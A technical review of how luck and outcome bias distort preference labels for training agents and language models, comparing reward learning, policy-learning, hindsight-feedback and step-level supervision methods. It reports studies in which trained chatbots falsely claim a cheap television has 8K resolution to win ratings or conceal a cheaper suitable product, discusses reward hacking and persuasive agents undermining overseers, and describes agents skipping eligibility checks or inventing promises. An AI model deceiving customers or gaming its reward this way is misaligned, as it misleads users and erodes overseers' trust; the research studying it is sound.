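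Luck can also hide a good choice when gains and losses are equally large and equally common. At the fork, the tunnel is 5 points better than the road on average. Labelers with *k* = 1 who judge by results almost always choose the tunnel if the vehicle comes out at the near exit, but almost never if it comes out at the far one. Overall, they choose the tunnel in 50.3% of comparisons, while labelers who judge by regret would choose it in 99.3%. More data helps here, but it would take about 90,000 comparisons for the tunnel's lead to reach even two standard errors.

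*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes a more general version of this problem. The paper defines *hidden context* as anything, such as the labeler's identity or errors, that affects a label but isn't an input to the learned score. The result of a gamble also fits this definition if the program scores only the action.

With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the usual way of fitting scores provably ranks alternatives by their *Borda count*. This is the average probability that labelers prefer an alternative to the others, and it corresponds to a well-known voting rule. A strong preference may therefore count for no more than a weak one. In one hypothetical case, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about a grant for low-income students,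 so they outvote the minority who need the information badly. Similarly, an action that usually turns out slightly better than a safer one can rank above it, even if it occasionally ends in disaster.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify conditions under which averaging works. The fitted scores have the same order as the true averages if the hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every alternative, and that distribution isn't too unusual. Luck would meet this condition if every action were equally risky, but it doesn't when one action is a gamble and the other is safe.

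Without such a condition, no method can always recover the right order from these comparisons. Suppose consistent labelers choose the risky action 90% of the time. The labels would be the same whether its occasional loss was 20 points, which makes its average −1.1, or 2 points, which makes its average +0.7.

Their remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each alternative. They tested it on simulated alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's value was its number. From 0.8 up, its value was either twice its number or zero, with equal probability, so it equaled the number on average. Ordinary fitting followed the Borda count, which is 0.80 for the alternative numbered 0.7 but only 0.50 for the one numbered 0.9, although the second is worth more on average. The new method correctly gave wide ranges to the alternatives from 0.8 up.

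A wide range is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which action is better. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest judging alternatives by the low end of their range. In a test on language models, this reduced how often a harmful answer to a manipulative prompt got the higher learned score from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The hidden context in that test came from mixing labels about helpfulness with labels about harmlessness. If we applied the same rule to luck, we would reject the bet that can lose 20 points, but we could also reject the tunnel, which is a good bet.

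Agent segments allow a more direct solution, because the recording usually shows what happened after each action. If the program uses that result as an input to the score, the result is no longer hidden.

### Learning a policy directly from labels

Some methods skip the reward and use labels to adjust the agent's *policy*, its probability of taking each action in each state. *Contrastive Preference Learning* does this by replacing regret with a quantity that it can calculate from the policy. *Advantage* is minus the regret of an action, so the best action has an advantage of 0. In a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, the advantage of an action equals α times the logarithm of the probability that the best policy takes it, where α sets how much variety is worth. The score of a segment π assigns is then

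$$f(\sigma) = \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where π(*a* | *s*) is the policy's probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. With unlimited labels, the method finds the best policy, but the proof assumes that labelers judge by regret.

If labelers judge by results, luck in the outcomes directly affects the policy. With α = 1 and a single choice, the formula predicts that labelers prefer the risky action exactly as often as the policy takes it. An agent trained on the outcome labels above would therefore take the bad bet 66% of the time, compared with 25% if the labels followed regret. Lowering α to 0.1, which makes the policy less varied, would raise the 66% to 99.9%.

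A learned reward can avoid this by assigning a high value to being at the near exit. *Contrastive Preference Learning* can't, because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so the actions in a state can't all have high scores. Any preference for the lucky exit therefore has to change the probabilities of the actions in the clip.

The main tests of the method used simulated labels based on estimated regret, so they don't show how it handles luck. The method also learned from human labels on simulated walking and hopping robots. It scored 109.1 on one dataset, compared with 88.6 for a method that learned a reward first, but 48.3 compared with 71.6 on another. *Contrastive Preference Learning* suggests that the second dataset's labels may not have followed regret, since one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

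Simulations by Knox and colleagues also suggest that wrongly assuming regret can hurt performance. In environments without chance, a program based on regret but trained on partial-return labels did worse than one based on partial return but trained on regret labels.

*SP3O*, from August 2026, also adjusts the policy directly, but its design allows for chance. It has labelers compare the same pair of segments many times, then converts the proportion *p* who prefer the first segment into a difference in points:

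$$D = \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

This reverses the logistic rule before the program averages over different pairs. For the bad bet, it would ideally give +1 for pairs in which the risky action won and −20 for pairs in which it lost. The weighted average is −1.1, which is correct. Repeated labels let the program measure how large the difference in each pair was, and the luck then cancels across pairs. Repeating the labels doesn't remove the luck within a pair, because every labeler sees the same clip.

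Large differences are hard to measure. *SP3O* used 50 simulated labels per pair in its robot experiments. If a segment lost 20 points, probably none of 50 labelers would prefer it, and the formula would give minus infinity. A program that counted this as one labeler in 50 would estimate the loss at only 3.9 points, so the bad bet would appear to be worth about +0.5 on average. Showing that the loss exceeds 9 points, the size at which the bet stops being worthwhile, would take more than 8,000 labels for a single pair. Fifty labels would work much better if the stakes were smaller or the labelers more erratic.

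In these experiments, the simulated labels also counted the reward the agent earned in the rest of the run, which includes luck after the segment ended. *SP3O*'s method still beat the other methods on the longest runs in all three robot tasks for at least one segment length. But it needs labels throughout training, and *SP3O* suggests getting them from fixed rules or another AI system where human labels would cost too much.

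### Mistaking advantage for reward

A program can also make the opposite mistake and treat labels about decisions as labels about rewards. Knox and colleagues (2023) show that it then learns an estimate of advantage but uses that estimate as a reward. This does less harm than one might expect, because the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and the others have negative advantages. An agent that maximizes total advantage will therefore choose the best action each time.

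But small errors can add up. If driving around a block has a total score slightly above 0, the agent can collect that score forever and never reach the destination. If every such loop scores below 0, the agent will tend to finish even in a task where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that took the action with the highest score. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the loop scores correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75.

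They recommend adding segments that continue after the task has ended, with the reward there fixed at 0. This moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

Luck in the labels can create the same kind of error. After learning from outcome labels, a program that scores only actions rates the bad bet at +0.65 and the safe action at 0. If the agent could return to the same choice after every bet, adding up the scores would favor betting forever, although each bet loses 1.1 points on average. An agent that took the action with the highest score would also choose the bet.

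For language models, a program can average out some of the luck before it creates a label. Kim and colleagues describe a common way to label the intermediate steps of a mathematical solution. The program completes the solution several times from a given step and records how often the answer is right, so one lucky completion has little effect on the label. They object that training then uses this figure as an immediate reward for the step, although it depends on how the model is likely to continue.

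### Copying the runs that went well

Luck can mislead an agent even without human labels. In 2019, researchers proposed training agents to predict which action had come before a given total reward. They then asked the agent for a high reward, and it chose the action that had usually come before one. Decision Transformer, from 2021, is the best-known example of this method.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed why this fails when chance matters. In their simplest example, one action always pays 1 point, while another pays 1 point half the time but averages −2.5. The training data contains both equally often, along with a third action that never pays exactly 1 point. Among the runs that earned 1 point, two-thirds used the reliable action and one-third used the gamble. An agent asked for 1 point copies these proportions, so its average is

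$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

More data doesn't change the proportions of good and bad luck in the labels. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle game 2048, an agent trained on a full set of 5 million frames did no better than one trained on 5% of it.

Paster and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a run reached it gives no information about the run's chance events. A high total reward usually doesn't meet this condition, but a high average reward for a way of acting can. Their method, ESPER, groups runs by how the agent acted and uses a second network to check that the groups don't help predict chance events. It then gives every run in a group that group's average reward. In the game 2048, the agent's best success rate rose from 57% to 81%.

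They also explain that the problem was easy to miss because most standard tests, such as simulated robots and Atari games, involve little or no chance. *SP3O* was tested on robot tasks of this kind, so its success there is weak evidence that it can handle luck.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) have since raised a similar concern about preference learning in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*. They note that a poor agent can reach a good state by luck, and a good agent can end up in a bad one. They worry mainly that a program will attribute the results of poor behavior to chance. Their method records which policy produced each segment and accounts for how that policy would have continued.

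They tested the method on robot data from policies that succeeded 20% or 50% of the time. After training, the robot picked an object out of a bin in 59.7% of attempts, compared with 1.2% for *Contrastive Preference Learning*. It opened a door in 25.8% of attempts, compared with 32.0% for a method that learned a reward. The labels again came from estimated regret, so they contained no preference for lucky results. Knowing which policy drove the vehicle wouldn't correct a label that favored the vehicle for coming out at the near exit.

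The table compares how luck affects each type of learner when labels or training examples reflect outcomes.

| Type of learner | What luck does | What removes or reduces the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each result, then plans over all possible results | Cancels if the scores have the right sizes and the agent knows the odds | Labels that reveal sizes as well as order |
| Scores only the action | Can make frequent small wins outweigh a rare large loss, however many labels there are | Scoring the result as well, or labels that follow regret |
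| Adjusts the policy directly, as in *Contrastive Preference Learning* | Makes actions that happened to turn out well more probable | Labels that follow regret |
| Estimates the difference for each pair first, as in *SP3O* | Cancels across pairs if the estimates are accurate | Many labels per pair, especially when differences are large |
| Uses scores for actions as rewards | Can make repeating a bad bet look profitable | Scoring the result as well, or labels that follow regret |
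| Copies runs with a high total reward | Copies bad bets that happened to win | Using the average reward for each way of acting |

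## Whether labelers should see how a segment ended

A designer who wants labels to reflect decisions rather than luck can try ending each clip before chance affects the outcome. If the clips end as the vehicles enter the tunnel, two vehicles that made the same choice look the same, and the labeler can't favor the one that got out by luck.

### Cutting the clip short

Cutting the ending from a segment works best when labelers already know the odds of each outcome. For example, a labeler who knows where a tunnel's exits are can compare driving through it with staying on the road, without watching the vehicle come out. Without that knowledge, the labeler needs to see the ending, because it is the only evidence about where the tunnel leads.

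The robots gripping a glass show how much that evidence can be worth. Suppose a firm grip holds the glass 90% of the time and a loose grip 60% of the time, and a labeler compares one clip of each but can't tell the grips apart by sight. Without the endings, the labeler can only guess and is right half the time. With the endings, only the loose grip fails in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs, only the firm grip fails in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%, and the results match in the other 58%. A labeler who picks the glass that held, and guesses when the results match, is right in

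$$0.36 + 0.58 \times 0.5 = 65\%$$

of comparisons. Hiding the endings would throw that gain away.

A labeler who can judge grips by sight has less to gain and may lose. Suppose the labeler's eye is right 95% of the time whatever happens to the glass, but the labeler follows the result whenever only one glass falls. Accuracy is then 0.36 + 0.58 × 0.95, or about 91%, so the endings have made an expert worse. The break-even point depends on how reliably the results reveal the better grip:

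| Firm grip holds | Loose grip holds | If only one glass falls, chance that the loose grip dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 60% | 86% |
| 75% | 65% | 62% |

A labeler who follows results will be more accurate without seeing them if the labeler's own judgment is more accurate than the figure in the last column. That figure is lower when chance matters more. A labeler who weighted each result correctly would never do worse for seeing it, but the behavior of the principals in the dice game suggests that people don't weight results correctly.

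Cutting also requires the designer to know where chance affects the outcome. In the driving game this happens at the tunnel, but a glass can slip at any moment. The cut also removes whatever the agent did next, so labelers can't see how well it recovered from bad luck. The designer could show the drive from the tunnel's far exit as a separate clip and compare it only with other clips that start there.

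Removing the ending from a segment, even carefully, may not hide how it turned out. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) had language models diagnose emergency patients from different descriptions of the same cases. Four models averaged 25.4% correct with information from around the time the patient arrived, 39.7% with the kind of summary that benchmarks use, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge notes, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every text left these gaps almost unchanged, because other words still pointed to the answer. Zhu and colleagues treat the gaps as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since the hospital's records contain no doctor's notes from the moment of arrival.

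Labelers could pick up similar clues if someone captions the clips after the run ends or selects them from runs that succeeded. To hide the result properly, the designer has to choose and describe each clip without using the result.

### Showing several endings or stating the odds

A designer with a simulator can rerun the trip from the fork with new random outcomes and show the labeler several trips through the same tunnel. If the labeler compares the tunnel's average result with the road's, the tunnel looks worse 50% of the time with one trip, 12.5% with three, and about 5% with ten.

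Labelers need to see many more endings when disasters are rare. In the discussion of training, one bet gains 1 point 90% of the time and loses 20 points otherwise. Ten endings of that bet would include no losses about 35% of the time, and a labeler would need to see 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair of ordinary clips, so watching 29 endings for each clip would make labels far more expensive. The designer must also be able to rewind the environment exactly, which isn't possible after a robot has dropped a real glass.

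Stating the odds takes less work. The designer could end the clip at the tunnel and add a caption saying that the vehicle is equally likely to come out 4 or 24 moves from the destination. It would be better still for the caption to say that the trip takes an average of 15 moves through the tunnel, including the move to enter it, and 20 by road. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed scores to labelers, which required the reward to be known already. Writing a caption about distances requires only knowing how the environment works, though the caption helps only if labelers care about distance.

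Stating the odds doesn't stop labelers from being influenced by an outcome they can still see. Baron and Hershey stated the odds in every bypass case, and the outcome still changed the ratings. A caption that gives the odds is therefore safer when the segment's ending is cut off, but the caption has to be right. If the designer wrongly believes that the exits are equally likely, every labeler will repeat the mistake, and they won't see an ending that could correct it.

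### When the agent can influence what labelers expect

Hiding the result leaves labelers to predict it, and some agents can influence the prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers. For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the customer has to ask about them. If customers rate the chatbot at the end of the conversation, a false claim that a cheap model has 8K resolution can earn a high rating.

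Their alternative, *hindsight simulation*, delays feedback until the customer has seen a simulated outcome. The customer decides what to buy, a program simulates what happens next, and the customer judges the chatbot after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and supplied the labels. It compared the service of two stores and picked the better one, producing 10,000 training labels in each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Liang and colleagues then measured how well the customers did. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. In one shopping experiment, simulated customers averaged −0.71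 with a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0.18 with one trained on feedback given in hindsight.

The researchers also tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who each shopped in one of 10 scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot before and after buyers learned whether the item met the requirement.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
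| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

The first row provides the strongest argument for showing labelers the results. People found the two chatbots about equally good at the end of the conversation, so more labels at that point would not have revealed which one was misleading them.

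The evidence about people is narrower than the table suggests, because people tested the finished chatbots but a language model simulated the training labels. To check those labels, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of 10 scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. But even if the true rate of agreement were 90%, the majority would agree with the model on all 10 scenarios about a third of the time. A majority vote also hides how much individuals disagreed.

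The simulated result also has to include anything the agent might hide. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight accurately described a suitable $950 model but said it was the only one, although another suitable model cost $770. The purchase met the customer's requirement, so the customer learned nothing that would lower the rating. Under the researchers' formula, the purchase scored 770/950, or about 0.81.

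### Whether one simulated result brings luck back

Chance played little part in these shopping experiments. When customers learned whether a television had 8K resolution, they learned a fact that was usually available to the chatbot when it gave its advice. The result was therefore good evidence about the advice, so the improvement doesn't show that hindsight feedback would work in the tunnel example.

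The theory behind the method allows for chance by using the average result over repeatedly simulated futures as the target. Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight feedback approaches an ideal as the simulated future gets longer. However, the proof compares what happened in two particular futures, so a longer future reduces the part that labelers can't see but doesn't remove the luck.

Labelers' choices depend heavily on how many simulated results each labeler sees. One example is the bet that usually gains 1 point but sometimes loses 20. As before, labelers who follow the logistic rule choose it over the safe action 66% of the time if they judge by one result and 25% of the time if they know its true average. If they judge by the average of ten simulated results, they choose it 36% of the time.

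Showing labelers only one result per comparison brings back the full effect of luck on their judgments. Showing different results in later comparisons doesn't remove this effect if the program scores only the action. Labelers need to see several results at once, or the program needs to record which result each label was about.

Simulation still has an advantage over waiting for the real result, because it can be kept out of the agent's control. Liang and colleagues kept the chatbot's conversation out of the simulation of the product, so a false claim about a television couldn't affect what the simulated television was like. The simulator also didn't have to be especially good. In the shopping experiment that ended at 0.18, replacing the large simulator with the chatbot's own smaller model lowered the score only to 0.12.

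An agent may also be able to manipulate real results. *MONA* (2025) deals with agents that earn reward over several steps in ways their designers didn't intend, a problem known as *reward hacking*. Its remedy is close to the opposite of judging with hindsight, because an overseer rewards each action for how much it seems to improve the future, and training gives the agent no credit for what happens later. The agent then has little reason to learn a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand, even if the plan would produce impressive results. However, the method depends on the overseer making good predictions, which a persuasive chatbot can undermine.

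### Rewarding steps or final answers

Researchers who train language models face a related choice between *outcome supervision*, which rewards a correct final answer, and *process supervision*, which rewards each sound step toward it. A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through faulty reasoning, just as a driver can take the wrong branch and still arrive early.

Mohammadi (2026) summarizes the results so far in *trajectory-judge*. A 2022 study found that feedback on the result and feedback on the steps can produce similar rates of wrong final answers, but that getting the steps right requires feedback on the steps. Studies from 2024 found that feedback on steps also trains better *verifiers* (models that check solutions). In 2025, researchers were testing whether models could find the first error in a chain of reasoning. By 2026, much of the debate had moved to agents that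 use tools, and benchmarks increasingly score the whole run as well as its result. Some checks that look only at the result still pass runs that broke the rules or returned nothing.

Mohammadi's own experiment uses a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent must check that a customer is eligible before paying a refund. It starts with 100 correct runs and adds 300 copies that each contain one fault. In 200 of these copies, the final reply is identical to the correct run's. In one type of fault, the agent pays a refund without checking eligibility. If the customer was eligible anyway, the result is right even though the decision was careless.

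A language model that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 faults, depending on the type. It flagged correct runs just as often, so its flags didn't separate faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the correct runs. Even then, it caught only 9 of 50 faults in which the agent added an invented promise to its reply.

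The judge's flag rates depended on its instructions as well as on what it could see. When the model could see every step but was told to judge only the reply, its flag rate on the 200 hidden faults exceeded its rate on the matching correct runs by 69 percentage points, instead of 100. A labeler comparing segments is in that position, with both the actions and the ending on the screen. The desk involves no chance, so the experiment can't show how the judge would treat an agent that followed every rule but was unlucky.

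### Lessons written after bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* did vary chance. Each of its 256 invented tasks offered two tools, one that had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and another that had worked in 50% to 70%. A scripted agent used one of them and either succeeded or failed. A language model wrote a lesson from that run, and a new session of the same model read the lesson and chose a tool for the next run. The new session could also see the full record of both tools, and the better tool always remained the better choice after one more failure.

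Models that read a lesson drawn from an unlucky failure of the better tool switched to the worse one 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models that read an irrelevant note. A lesson drawn from a lucky success of the worse tool did almost no harm, since models chose that tool again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% without it.

Some of the switching may have been reasonable. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the record stated that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the other half. Without that statement the odds were uncertain, so a model could fairly take a recent failure as a sign that the tool was currently broken. The 4.2-point effect is more clearly an error. The results also suggest that stating the odds reduces outcome bias in language models but doesn't eliminate it, although the two halves used different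 tasks.

The 11 models varied widely around the average. Qwen 3.8 Max switched to the worse tool in 39.1% of runs after reading a lesson from an unlucky failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

The instructions for writing lessons probably contributed. After a failure, they told the model to work out why the run had failed, which assumes something was wrong with the run. The 11.6% fell to 7.5% when the instructions included three more sentences asking whether the decision had been sound given what was known beforehand. It fell to 3.1% when the model got the same instructions after successes and failures, with permission to say that nothing needed to change. Neither remedy worked for every model, and both had little effect on Mistral Large 4. The failures in this experiment were never informative, so the experiment can't show whether the remedies would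 also stop a model from noticing that a tool really had broken.

### Outcome bias in language-model judges

Designers increasingly use language models in place of human labelers, as Liang and colleagues did, so it matters whether the models also show outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews research showing that they favor longer answers and their own writing, and that fake references can sway them. One set of tests for six cognitive biases found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. None of these findings comes from a test that held a decision fixed and varied how it turned out by chance.

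The closest evidence is mixed. *Lessons from Luck* cites a 2024 study in which language models judging legal responsibility showed much larger hindsight effects than people do. But when GPT-4.1 mini imitated the people surveyed by Toubia and colleagues, its ratings of the bypass decision didn't differ significantly by whether the patient lived or died. This is weak evidence of fairness because the patient who died had the better odds, and a judge that raised its rating for the odds and lowered it for the death could produce the same result. The ratings were also all favorable, which left little room for a difference.

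Models that imitate people may be too rational to stand in for them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulated participants showed more knowledge than the people they copied and fewer of the usual inconsistencies. A designer who tests a labeling screen on such models could wrongly conclude that it prevents outcome bias in human labelers.

More information doesn't always help a judge. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a benchmark for models that judge how agents use tools, showing the models the correct answer sometimes made their verdicts worse, while giving them a structured list of criteria improved their verdicts by up to 6.5 points.

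Researchers could easily build a direct test from existing parts. The judge would see the record of both tools, read about an agent that chose the better one, and rate the choice. Researchers could pair runs that differ only in their result, following Mohammadi's method, and subtract the rate at which the judge faults lucky runs from the rate for unlucky runs. If the record states that failures are independent, the difference would be zero for an unbiased judge.

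### Which policy fits which task

Labelers should see how a segment ended if chance hardly affects the task, as in many simulated robot tasks. They are then unlikely to reward luck, and the ending may reveal a mistake that was hard to see in the actions.

If chance matters and the designer knows the odds, it is better to cut the clip before the outcome and show labelers the odds, the average outcome, or a set of possible endings. This suits games and simulators. It works only if labelers can follow the information, so the designer should first check that they choose correctly in cases where the right answer is known.

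If chance affects the result and nobody knows the odds, hiding the ending discards some of the best evidence. Labelers should then see what happened, ideally in many runs of the same kind, and the program should score each result separately so that it can average them itself. The exception is experts who can judge an action by sight, and the table of grips gives a rough idea of how accurate their judgment must be.

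A designer who is unsure whether to show the result could collect two labels for each pair, one before the result appears and one after. Yang and colleagues describe outcome-bias experiments that work this way and use the change between the two ratings to measure the effect of the result. Any shift toward the luckier clip would be outcome bias if labelers know the odds, but part of it may be learning if they don't. The second label takes extra time, and some people will repeat their first answer to seem consistent, so the shift may understate the influence of the result.

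If an agent can mislead labelers about what will happen, as a chatbot can, they need to see consequences that the agent doesn't control, and several of them when chance is involved. If the agent can also stage the consequences, a good ending is no longer reliable evidence, and labelers should approve only actions whose purpose they understand.
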